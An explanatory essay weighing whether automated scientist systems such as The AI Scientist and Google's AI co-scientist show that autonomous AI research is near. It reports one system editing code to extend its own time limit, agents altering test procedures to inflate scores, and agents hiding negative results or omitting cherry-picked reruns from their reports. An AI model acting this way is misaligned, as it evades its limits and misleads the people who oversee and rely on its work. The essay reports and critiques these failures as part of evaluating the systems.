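# Automated scientist systems as evidence for and against near-term autonomous AI research

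## What automated scientist systems are and how they work

Automated scientist systems are programs that use language models to carry out several steps of research, such as proposing ideas, running experiments and writing papers. The best known are The AI Scientist and the AI co-scientist. The AI Scientist produces complete machine learning papers. The Tokyo company Sakana AI released it in August 2024 with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia, and followed it with version 2 in April 2025. The AI co-scientist, which Google introduced in February 2025, produces hypotheses for people to test, mainly in the life sciences. The dispute is over whether the papers and hypotheses these systems already produce show that AI will soon do research on its own.

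It is easy to confuse whether a system can finish a piece of research with whether the result is correct and new, or with how much of the work people did. A finished paper shows that a system can finish a paper, but it takes separate evidence to show whether the paper's claims are correct and new, and how much of the work people did.

Whether AI can soon do research by itself matters a great deal for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend and checking that they do. Much of this work consists of machine learning experiments on a computer, which is the kind of work The AI Scientist does. If AI soon does research by itself, it will speed up the building of stronger AI, and alignment research may keep pace only if AI speeds that up too. But alignment results are of little use if nobody can evaluate them, and *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues,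 2024), the paper that introduced the system, already warned that future models may propose ideas that people find hard to evaluate.

### The first AI Scientist

Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, is a scaffold, meaning a program that gives an existing language model tools, memory and a sequence of steps to follow. Sakana AI trained no new language model for it. The model can be replaced, and Lu and colleagues ran the scaffold with four different ones, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

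Work begins with a template, which is runnable starter code that people write. Each template trains a small model, such as a language model that learns from the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes, and includes plotting code and an empty paper layout. There were three templates: one for language models, one for diffusion models (which learn to turn random noise into data) and one for grokking (a network's sudden jump from memorising its training examples to solving the general problem).

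The AI Scientist can rewrite the template's code freely, but the people who made the template have already partly set the research question. The diffusion template, for example, includes four sets of two-dimensional points (one in the shape of a dinosaur), a baseline network, and a measure of how closely the generated points match the real ones.

The next step is generating ideas. The designers prompt the language model to act as an ambitious PhD student, show it the template and the ideas so far, and ask for another. They supply one or two simple examples, such as changing the learning rate, and a run adds about fifty more. The model gives each of its ideas a title, an experimental plan, and scores from 1 to 10 for interest, feasibility and novelty.

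To filter out ideas that are not new, the model runs keyword searches on Semantic Scholar, an online database of research papers. In each of up to ten rounds, it sends a query, reads the top ten abstracts, and then either searches again or marks the idea as novel or not novel. The designers advise in the prompt that a query works best when the model can recall the exact name of the paper or its authors. This is a real weakness in the check, because a search that works well for papers the model half remembers is poor at finding the same idea under a different name.

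The system passes the idea to Aider, an open-source coding assistant, which plans up to five experiments and runs them in order, changing the code as it goes. When a script crashes or exceeds its time limit, Aider receives the error message and gets up to four more attempts. After every experiment, it writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal and revises the plan for the next. In one diffusion run, the idea was to split the template's single network into two parallel branches, one for the overall shape of the data and one for local detail, with a learned weight to balance them. Aider rewrote the network and trained it on the same four sets of points.

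A system that can edit code may try to change the limits set on it. Sakana AI reported a case in which experiments ran past the time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The company's remedy is sandboxing, which means running the code in a closed environment where it cannot reach such controls.

Then the system writes the paper. Aider fills in the empty layout section by section, from introduction to conclusion, and is instructed to use only results from the notes and only real citations. The system searches Semantic Scholar for references over twenty more rounds. It then makes one more pass to cut repetition and sends any formatting errors back to Aider to fix.

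The last step is the Automated Reviewer, a language-model system that scores papers and recommends acceptance or rejection. It follows the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. It writes five reviews of a paper and merges them into a single verdict, as a senior reviewer would. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which describes both versions and appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, acknowledges that even the updated reviewer reads the paper without searching the literature or looking at the experiment logs. It can therefore judge whether a paper reads like sound, new work, but it can't verify that it is.

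The whole process cost less than $15 a paper. A run of about fifty ideas took some twelve hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

### What version 2 changed

Version 1 needed a new template for each topic and ran its experiments in sequence, each building on the one before. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) removed both constraints in version 2, which produced the paper that later passed peer review at a conference workshop.

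People give version 2 a description of a topic, such as a workshop's call for papers, instead of a template. The language model drafts something close to a grant proposal and searches the literature while it develops the idea. It then writes the baseline code itself and, where it can, downloads data from Hugging Face, a public library of datasets and models.

A component called the experiment manager takes the work through four stages. Stage 1 produces a minimal version that runs. Stage 2 tunes its settings. Stage 3 carries out the research plan, and Stage 4 runs ablations, which remove or vary one component at a time to find out whether it mattered.

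Within each stage, the system runs a tree search, trying many versions of an experiment in branches and continuing from the most promising ones. Each node in the tree is one complete attempt, with its plan, script, results and figures. The language model writes the script, and the system runs it immediately. If the script crashes, the system labels the node buggy and stores the error message. If the script finishes, the system draws figures from the results and passes them to a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text. If that model finds a missing legend or a misleading plot, the system also labels the node buggy. Every other node counts as non-buggy, which means only that the code ran to the end and the figures passed inspection, so a non-buggy node can still test the wrong thing.

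The system then selects several nodes and grows a child from each at the same time. With a probability that people set in advance, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise it picks the non-buggy node that a language model rates most promising and tries to improve it. At the end of a stage, a language model chooses the best node, which becomes the root of the next stage's tree. The system also repeats the chosen experiment with different random seeds so that the paper can report averages and spreads.

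For the workshop papers, Yamada and colleagues allowed 21 nodes in Stage 1 and 12 in each later stage, with at most an hour per node and 15 hours per paper. Running 57 one-hour experiments one after another would take more than two days, so the design depends on running them in parallel.

The vision model also addresses a limitation that Sakana AI acknowledged in version 1, which could not view its own output and sometimes produced unreadable plots or tables wider than the page. Version 2 uses the model again at the writing stage to check that captions match their figures and that no figure appears twice.

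### One idea in the tree

The 2026 paper by Yamada and colleagues includes the log of a run from August 2025. The idea concerned shortcuts. Suppose that in a set of handwritten digits most of the 3s are red. A network may learn to recognise the colour and ignore the shape, and it will then fail on a green 3. The system proposed to train the network on the usual error ℓ plus a penalty:

ℓ + λ‖∂ℓ/∂α‖²

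Here α controls how much colour the image has, from full colour to grey, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If a small change in colour changes the error a lot, the penalty is large, so training pushes the network to stop relying on colour.

In Stage 1 the system tried this on coloured digits and measured accuracy on the worst-performing of 20 combinations of digit and colour. One working node reached 70% and two others reached about 95%, although all three used the same idea. A system that follows a single sequence of experiments would have continued from whichever working node came first.

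Stage 2 varied the learning rate, batch size and length of training, and added a second dataset, coloured pictures of clothing. In the best node, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy on digits from 94.4% to 95.4% but lowered it on clothing from 31.5% to 31.1%. The paper gives two versions of the rule for moving to the next stage. The methods section requires stable training and successful runs on at least two datasets, while the supplement requires code that outperforms the baseline. The run moved on, although under the supplement's stricter wording this node passes on one dataset and narrowly fails on the other.

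Stage 3 compared three variants of the penalty and added a third dataset, small photographs with a warm or cool tint. In the node listed as best in the log, every method, including the baseline with no penalty, reached 100% on digits and clothing, so those two datasets were no longer useful for comparing the methods. On the photographs, the baseline scored 80.9% on the worst group, the best variant 81.5%, and a variant called Multi-Scale 71.1%. According to the vision model's summary of the figures, Multi-Scale reduced the reliance on shortcuts in the photographs, but its score in the same record was the lowest of any method. This single log entry is little evidence of how often such errors occur, but it shows how one could reach a finished paper, since the model that writes the text works from these records.

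Stage 4 ran ten ablations. One of them compared four ways of setting λ during training, from a fixed value to one that rises and falls in cycles.

### The AI co-scientist

Both versions of The AI Scientist are end-to-end systems that cover every step from the idea to the finished paper. They can do this because their experiments run entirely on a computer. The AI co-scientist is a hypothesis generator and does not run experiments.

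Co-Scientist uses a group of agents, which are copies of Google's Gemini model with different instructions and tools. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), published alongside the system's *Nature* paper in May 2026, sorts the agents into three phases. In the first, one agent proposes hypotheses from the scientific literature, and another groups similar ones so that the search stays broad. In the second, the debate phase, a reflection agent criticises the hypotheses as a peer reviewer would, and a ranking agent compares them in pairs. In the third, an evolution agent combines and revises the leading hypotheses, while a meta-review agent collects the lessons of the debates and drafts the final proposal. A supervisor agent divides up the research goal and assigns the work. Most of the computing goes into checking hypotheses against papers and databases, such as UniProt for proteins.

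The ranking works like a chess league. Every hypothesis has an Elo rating, a number that rises with a win and falls with a loss, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. Take two hypotheses with invented ratings, A at 1,300 and B at 1,200. The standard Elo formula gives B's chance of winning as

1 / (1 + 10^((1,300 − 1,200)/400)) ≈ 0.36

Suppose B wins the debate. If one debate can change a rating by at most 32 points, a common choice in chess, B gains 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20 points, which raises B to 1,220 and lowers A to 1,280. If A had won, as the ratings predicted, only about 12 points would have moved from B to A. After many such comparisons, the hypotheses that do best in debates have the highest ratings, and the evolution agent concentrates on them.

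Gemini also judges these debates, so a high rating means that a language model tends to pick that hypothesis as the winner. Researchers can use the ratings to decide which hypotheses to read first, but a high rating is not yet a reason to believe a hypothesis.

A scientist sets the research goal and reviews the agents' finished proposal. If it looks worthwhile, people test it in the laboratory, as they did with the co-scientist's ideas on liver fibrosis and antimicrobial resistance. Google DeepMind calls the co-scientist a partner in research, not a replacement for scientific expertise, and Nature Asia reports that its developers emphasize that a scientist would always be in the loop.

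The two designs therefore provide different evidence about autonomous research. Papers from The AI Scientist are evidence that software can get from an idea to a manuscript, but other language models do most of the checking along the way. Laboratory experiments can refute the co-scientist's hypotheses, which is a much harder test, but people have to run them.

| System | What people supply | What the system does | Who checks the result |
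|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, version 1 | A template with data, baseline and measure; one or two sample ideas | Proposes ideas, searches for earlier work, changes the code, runs experiments, writes the paper | The Automated Reviewer, then any person who reads the paper |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | A topic and a computing budget; for the workshop, also the choice of ideas to run and papers to submit | Proposes ideas, writes all the code, runs four stages of tree search, writes the paper | Language and vision models during the run; for the workshop, human reviewers |
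| AI co-scientist | A research goal and the laboratory work | Generates, criticises, ranks and revises hypotheses | Other agents first, then scientists in the laboratory |

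## The case that autonomous AI research is near

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, and David Ha of Sakana AI guided the work on The AI Scientist. They and their co-authors argue that the system already carries out the whole research cycle on its own and that its papers improve with each generation of language models. Sakana AI adds that, in the history of machine learning, systems have tended to surpass people at a task soon after they began to do it, even badly.

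In the *Nature* paper, Yamada and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that the length of task AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, it grows about elevenfold in two years. They expect this growth to fix many of the system's coding and debugging failures. They are less sure that models will stop making confident mistakes or that they can come up with deeply original ideas.

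All of this is extrapolation, so it matters how good the existing results are and how well anyone has measured the improvement.

### The workshop paper

The best-known result comes from a workshop at ICLR 2025, one of the three leading machine learning conferences. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative results and cases where deep learning disappoints. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three papers by version 2, out of 43 that the workshop reviewed. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45% and above the average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short of acceptance.

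The team then withdrew it, as everyone had agreed beforehand, so the organisers skipped the meta-review in which they normally make the final decision. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper at that stage, although they later said that they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. When the team reviewed its own three papers by the main conference's standards, it rejected all of them.

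The successful paper tests a reasonable idea for improving compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, as when someone who can add and multiply works out a sum that mixes the two. The system trained a small network on artificial arithmetic expressions and added a penalty whenever the network's representation of one symbol differed greatly from its representation of the previous symbol. The penalty did not help and sometimes did harm, as the paper reported. Reviewers liked the clear negative result but wanted to know why the penalty should have helped.

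The team found a worse problem in the code. The program had drawn its training and test expressions at random from the same generator without checking for duplicates, so about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. This is serious for a paper about generalisation. Suppose a network is right on every expression it has already seen and on half of the new ones. It scores 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.5, or 78.5%. If the penalty raised its accuracy on new expressions from 50% to 60%, the score would rise only to 82.8%. The test would hide more than half of the improvement, so a finding of "no improvement" is weak evidence that the penalty doesn't help.

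The two reviews that the team had permission to publish do not mention the overlap. The reviewers could hardly have found it from the manuscript alone, and one chose a confidence rating that allows for having misunderstood central parts of the paper. Passing this review is good evidence that the system can finish a presentable paper, but much weaker evidence that the paper is correct.

People also did more than the announcement suggests. In their April 2025 report, Yamada and colleagues write that after people changed the system's prompt, it produced about forty ideas, half on core machine learning and half on practical applications. The team chose three ideas, ran each several times with different random seeds, and submitted the best manuscript for each. The *Nature* paper gives higher counts of 25 core ideas and 136 applied ones, followed by 30 experiments and 37 write-ups. The successful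 paper was one of 24 write-ups of the same idea. People discarded runs whose experiments did not match the hypothesis and drafts with broken citations or missing figures.

The team defends the selection by comparing it to a professor looking over many students' work and deciding what is ready to submit. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes review, and left how often it could do so for later. Nobody edited the text, code or results. They argue that without the selection, the same papers would still have appeared, along with many worse ones and at a greater total cost.

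This defence succeeds on the question of who wrote the paper. It is less convincing on autonomy, because people picked the one good manuscript out of 24, and that selection is a large part of a researcher's job. Although they were looking for experiments that failed to test their hypothesis, they still let through a paper with a 57% overlap.

The outcome also says little about the system's success rate. If each submitted paper has an independent chance p of acceptance, the probability of exactly one acceptance in three is

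3p(1 − p)²

The probability that exactly one of the three papers is accepted is 0.19 if p = 0.7, the workshop's ordinary acceptance rate, and 0.38 if p = 0.2. The result is therefore twice as likely at the lower rate, but a factor of two from three papers is weak evidence. Also, p is the success rate of papers that people had already picked as the best. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* quotes the information scientist Jodi Schneider, who thinks a mediocre graduate student would also get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%.

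The supporters have a stronger argument on cost. Clune says a paper costs around $140 and takes no more than 15 hours, while Schneider says a graduate student might need a full semester for a first accepted workshop paper. Even if all 30 experiments had cost $140 each, the total would be $4,200. At that price, it matters little that most attempts fail, if somebody can tell which ones succeeded.

### Do newer models do better research?

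The claim about speed rests on a trend in paper scores. The team ran The AI Scientist with eleven language models, from GPT-3.5 to the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had the Automated Reviewer score the papers. Scores rose with the models' release dates, and the correlation is far too strong to be due to chance. Sakana AI calls this improvement a "scaling law". Scores also rose when the team let the system run more experiments per paper, from 4 nodes in its search tree to 32.

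The samples are small. Each point on the release-date chart averages three or six papers, all from three ideas. For the computing chart, the team generated six papers at each setting, scored each five times, and treated the scores as 30 samples. Rescoring a paper shows how consistent the reviewer is, but not how well another paper would score, so the error bars on that chart are probably too narrow.

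The judge is a bigger problem. Yamada and colleagues tested it by comparing its decisions with the real decisions on papers submitted to ICLR. Their human benchmark comes from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two separate committees judged about 10% of the submissions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a judge accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Guessing gives about 0.5.

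| Judge | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate (rejected papers it accepts) | False negative rate (accepted papers it rejects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees, 2021 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

The 2025 papers are the fairer test, because the model behind the Automated Reviewer cannot have seen the decisions on them in training. The Automated Reviewer matches people on balanced accuracy but makes the opposite mistakes. It accepts about half of the papers that people rejected, while human committees reject about half of the papers that another committee would accept. The team acknowledges that the comparison is inexact, because the two groups of papers come from different conferences.

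Leniency does the most harm when most of the papers are weak. If people would accept 10 of 100 papers, then at the 2025 rates the Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 of those 10 and about 47 of the other 90. People would have rejected roughly 85% of the papers it accepted.

This does not by itself undermine the trend, because the chart plots scores instead of verdicts, and overrating every paper by the same amount raises the whole line without changing its slope. The Automated Reviewer also does not need to be precise. Given one accepted and one rejected paper from 2025, it ranks the accepted one higher about 65% of the time, which is enough to detect a trend over many papers if its mistakes are random.

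The slope is wrong if the reviewer overrates papers more when they are better written. Newer models write smoother, tidier papers, and the reviewer sees only the finished paper. The team measured the reviewer's accuracy on conference submissions written mostly by people, where careful writing and careful experiments probably tend to go together. A language model's paper can be well written and still have careless experiments, as the duplicated test data showed. The trend is therefore good evidence that newer models write better-looking papers, but weaker evidence that their research is better.

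The *Nature* paper also uses the scores to judge absolute quality, and reports that papers from recent models approach the borderline for workshops. This claim is less reliable than the trend, because the automated reviewer's strictness depends heavily on its prompt. An instruction to reject when in doubt lowered the false positive rate from 0.45 to 0.18, while the opposite instruction raised it to 0.88. With its usual prompt, the reviewer placed all three workshop submissions below the conference standard. After the team recalibrated it for workshops, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers had also liked, which is weak evidence in its favour.

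Some better evidence comes from the successor to The AI Scientist. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) used it to run 70 research projects on five machine learning tasks, with models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A program measured how well each project's method worked, and the Automated Reviewer scored the finished paper. Newer models again tended to earn higher scores, more clearly among Claude models than among GPT models. The paper scores also rose with the measured results, with a correlation of 0.44, so they partly reflect how well the methods worked. But the measured results account for only about a fifth of the variation in the reviewer's rankings. Lange and colleagues treat the score as a proxy, not as proof that a paper is correct.

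The measured results support Clune and Ha more strongly than any review score does. In one project, the system started from a published method that stores documents as small additions to a language model's weights. When a document was long, the additions interfered with one another. The system changed the method so that the question determined which addition to use, and this version reached 98.0% accuracy on an artificial retrieval test. None of the other kinds of change it tried exceeded 51.7%. In another project, the system designed an optimisation algorithm that matched or beat CMA-ES, a standard method, on five of seven control tasks that were not used during the search.

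Measured scores can also be misleading, though. In a project on mathematical reasoning, Lange and colleagues found that one coding agent had changed the test procedure in two of three runs, for example by taking a majority vote over several answers instead of the single answer the original test allowed. The changes inflated the score without improving the training method. Automatic checks missed them, but people found them in an audit.

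People also played a much larger part in the successor's one peer-reviewed paper, which the artificial life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted as a talk. They chose the direction, checked the results and references, and added text equal to 17.5% of the draft before submitting it. One of their corrections changed a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one to say that the two perform on a par.

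### The co-scientist's laboratory tests

Laboratory experiments can test an AI system's proposals without relying on an AI judge. Google's researchers asked the co-scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. Experts chose five of the 30 highest-ranked proposals to test, and three of the five killed leukaemia cells. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the developers' caution that the treatments would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment. The success rate is also hard to interpret because it partly reflects the experts' selection, and there is no comparison with drugs the experts would have proposed themselves.

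Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, compared the co-scientist's drug choices with his own in a test on liver fibrosis, a scarring process that can lead to cirrhosis. He asked the co-scientist for three existing drugs and picked two himself because they were prominent in the fibrosis literature. According to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026), he tried all five on live human liver cells. His two showed no benefit, while two of the co-scientist's three blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate. The best, the cancer drug vorinostat, blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring.

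Five drugs are too few to show that the co-scientist chooses better than Peltz. If two of the five work, three drugs picked at random would include both 3 times in 10. According to another account, experts selected the co-scientist's three drugs from 15 top-ranked proposals. If so, the experts deserve part of the credit.

The Digital Speaker's *AI ‘Superpowers’ or Just a Super Search Engine?* objects that the suggested treatments were not novel, because researchers had already studied all of them. Google DeepMind partly concedes this when it describes one of the drugs as a needle in a haystack that only a handful of papers had linked to liver fibrosis. Picking it out was still useful, especially as Peltz's better-known candidates failed. But because the link had already been published, this is evidence of skill at searching the literature more than of original thought.

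The co-scientist's most famous result concerns cf-PICIs, mobile pieces of bacterial DNA that build their own virus-like shells. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how cf-PICIs spread between bacterial species. Their experiments showed that cf-PICIs take tails from various phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, which lets them enter a wider range of hosts. Before publishing this, the team asked the co-scientist the same question. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that the co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding.

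Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* makes a poor comparison between a decade of human work and two days of computing. The decade included the experiments that confirmed the answer, while the co-scientist produced only a hypothesis and could draw on what the human team had already published. The team also chose the question, deliberately setting a problem it had already explored in its own experiments, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*.

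The material given to the system also contained a key part of the answer, because it included the team's 2023 paper on how these pieces of DNA steal phage tails to spread. The researchers then believed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but they later discovered that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The co-scientist therefore only had to extend the existing idea of tail-stealing beyond a limit the researchers had assumed, and it may have managed this simply because it overlooked the limit.

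Penadés accepts much of this. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he said, and he credits the system with putting the bits together. That is fair, because the people who knew the bits best had taken years to do the same. He and his co-authors also report that some of the co-scientist's five highest-ranked hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories. If any of that research succeeds, it will be better evidence than the match, because nobody knew the answer when the system proposed the hypothesis.

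The question of credit came up again on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced that a system of 950 agents running its model Claude had made a discovery in molecular biology (MIT Technology Review, *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, 2026). AI companies present such systems as discoverers rather than tools like the microscope. Critics object that this does not fit how science works, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and an ever-growing set of tools. The cf-PICI result is open to the same objection, since Penadés's team chose the question, published much of the groundwork and ran the experiments that confirmed the answer.

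### Clune's forecast and Liakata's reply

Clune calls the current papers "okay but not great". He told Scientific American that the near future will bring "a lot of slop and garbage", which peer review will have to deal with. He predicts that AI systems will eventually be far better at science than people, who will become curators of what the machines discover. He did not say when this will happen, and we can't estimate a date from a trend in review scores, because nobody knows what score would correspond to that level of ability.

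Maria Liakata, who studies natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London and was not involved in the work, sees no real novelty in the system's approach. She also doubts that science is heading towards full autonomy, and expects people and AI agents to work together, with people scrutinising the research and contributing to it. That kind of scrutiny revealed both the 57% overlap and the altered mathematics test, and Clune's forecast depends on AI learning to do it as well.

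## The case that the results show much less

Critics mostly accept that automated scientist systems can finish a paper. They argue that a finished paper does not necessarily contain a reliable or new result, and they think people still supply much of what makes the research good. Some of their evidence concerns version 1 of The AI Scientist, which is now old, so the relevance of that evidence depends largely on which of the system's faults have disappeared as models improved.

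### Version 1 in independent hands

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran version 1 with GPT-4o on a topic they chose themselves, reducing the energy use of recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products). They had expected to type in a request and wait, but a student first had to write the template and two sample ideas. The system then added ten more ideas.

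Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. One that ran was meant to save energy but used more computing power, and the system reported its better accuracy as a success. The novelty check classified micro-batching as new, although it is a standard technique in which a model learns from a few examples at a time. Several manuscripts contained invented numbers, and some placeholder text remained, such as "Conclusions Here". The median manuscript cited five works, and only 5 of the 34 citations were to works from 2020 or later.

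This was a small trial on one topic, and the team's verdict was more favorable than the list of faults suggests. They compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but found it remarkable that software could produce them for $6 to $15 and 3.5 hours of human work each. They called the faults "technical hurdles rather than fundamental barriers" and expected developers to overcome them.

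Beel and colleagues also warned that a reviewer who reads quickly may struggle to tell such a paper from human work. An error that leaves no trace in the manuscript is much harder to spot than a placeholder.

### Errors that the paper does not show

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for hidden errors under controlled conditions. The language model might have memorised an existing benchmark, so they invented a puzzle that, as far as they know, appears nowhere on the internet. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. For instance, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The researchers can make the puzzle harder by adding conditions or symbols or by lengthening the row, and they always know the right answer.

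Two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist, each had to develop a method that learns to classify the puzzle's rows, and then had to write a paper about it.

To test whether the systems cheated by using the test answers, the researchers flipped some of the test labels at random. If they flip 20%, a program that has learned the rule perfectly scores only 80%, because it disagrees with every flipped label. A score of 90% would mean the system had seen the answers. Neither system cheated this way, and the researchers found no sign that either picked whichever measure made its results look best.

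The systems did make careless choices. When asked to pick 4 of 20 datasets with meaningless names, they tended to choose either the first few on the list or the easier ones, on which earlier methods had scored well. They sometimes created their own data or used only part of the data provided, without saying so in their papers.

The worst flaw was in the internal scoring step that each system uses to choose which of its many experiments to write up. That step had access to the test results, and it favoured experiments that did well on the test even when their training or validation results were weak.

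An invented example shows the harm. Suppose a system tries ten variants of a method, all of which would be right 70% of the time in the long run, and tests each on 1,000 examples. Luck alone spreads the scores, with a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

If the ten scores are independent, the best is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above 70%, so the system reports about 72%. It appears to have found an improvement of two points, although no variant is better than any other. Every number in the paper is true, but the paper leaves out the other nine runs. Human researchers do this too, but software can make more attempts, which makes a lucky result more likely. Version 2 could try up to 57 experiments for each of its workshop papers.

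Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to audit the research for such flaws. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. The 51% doesn't measure how well human reviewers would do, but they can't see evidence that isn't in the manuscript either. Any peer review of the manuscript alone is therefore open to the same doubts as the workshop paper's review, which missed an overlap visible only in the code.

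As a remedy, Luo and colleagues propose that journals and conferences require the logs and code of AI-generated research. Many developers do not publish enough to meet that requirement. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems and found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run.

### Whether newer models have fixed this

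Much of this evidence comes from models that are now more than a year old, and supporters can reply that today's are far better. The largest test of that reply is *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), which uses 100 tasks built from published research in seven scientific fields. Each task described what researchers already knew and what remained unexplained, but left out the published answer. Eight combinations of model and coding tool, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, attempted every task, which made 800 runs. Another AI agent then checked every run's logs, code, data and report for 45 kinds of failure.

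| What the agent did | Share of the 800 runs |
|---|---|
| Found a critical flaw in its own work but reported the conclusion anyway | 82.5% |
| Claimed too much and hid negative results | 78.1% |
| Drew a conclusion that its method did not support | 77.5% |
| Described a method that its code did not carry out | 72.1% |
| Relied on shortcuts or circular validation, such as a test that could not fail | 69.0% |

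In one run, the agent's task was to learn from data how to solve a set of equations. The instructions happened to include the exact solution to one of them, so the agent submitted that formula without opening the training data. The formula's error was close to zero, so anyone looking only at the score would have counted the run as a great success.

Beel and colleagues were right about the technical hurdles, though. Crashes and other engineering problems made up only 7.9% of the failures that Fei and colleagues recorded. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each invented results in only 3 of 100 runs, compared with 36 for the worst model. But unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight combinations. Opus 4.8 had the fewest failures overall but still averaged 14 per run, compared with 18 for the worst. Better models can run the experiment and report real numbers, but they still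 draw conclusions the numbers don't justify.

The 82.5% figure calls for some caution. When human experts labelled 50 of the runs, they confirmed about 85% of the failures the judging agent had reported. But Fei and colleagues place less confidence in the group that includes this failure, because failures in that group take more judgement to identify. All 800 runs were by AI agents, so we can't tell how much worse the agents are than human researchers, who also exaggerate.

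Part of the problem may be fixable without a better model. If an agent writes that its own result is meaningless, the scaffold can reject the report until the agent changes the result or the claim. Sakana AI's latest system, The Agentic Scientist, has such a check: a separate agent compares the draft with the raw results and sends the draft back if it claims too much. Fei and colleagues did not test whether such checks would be enough. In Sakana AI's mathematics project, automatic checks missed the altered test procedure that people later found.

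More recent models also exaggerate. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, published a test in which agents had to invent a new way of training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors to match the improvement from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 15% of the human paper's gains, after adjusting for how much it slowed down training, and Sol seems to have copied earlier methods.

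Both models also deliberately reran nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest, the same mistake as in the example of the ten variants. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out.

Matching one human paper is a narrow test and probably a hard one, since most human researchers would also fail to match a given successful paper on demand. Owen and Bye write that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. Their result is stronger evidence about the models' honesty than about their ability, because a person had to check everything the models claimed.

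### Research judgement with and without a score

There is now good evidence against part of the claim, often made by critics, that AI lacks research taste, a sense of which problems and experiments are worth the effort. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated taste from coding skill by having the model under test describe its experiments in words, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. They recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding agent. The eight machine learning tasks each had a limit of 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor, and at least two experts attempted each task.

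Efficiency here compares how much computing time the best expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts have grown much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months, so the recent acceleration is more in how quickly models reach a good result than in how good the result is.

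Results were worse in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November report on six models that had attempted tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard expected of an employee. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

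An earlier round of the test in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives a clear example of poor judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Both results can be true, and differences between the models tested don't fully explain the gap, because Fable 5.1 was tested in both TasteVal and Epoch AI's October round. It was about 1.7 times as efficient as the best experts in TasteVal, although the interval includes 1, and it averaged 65% in Epoch AI's test.

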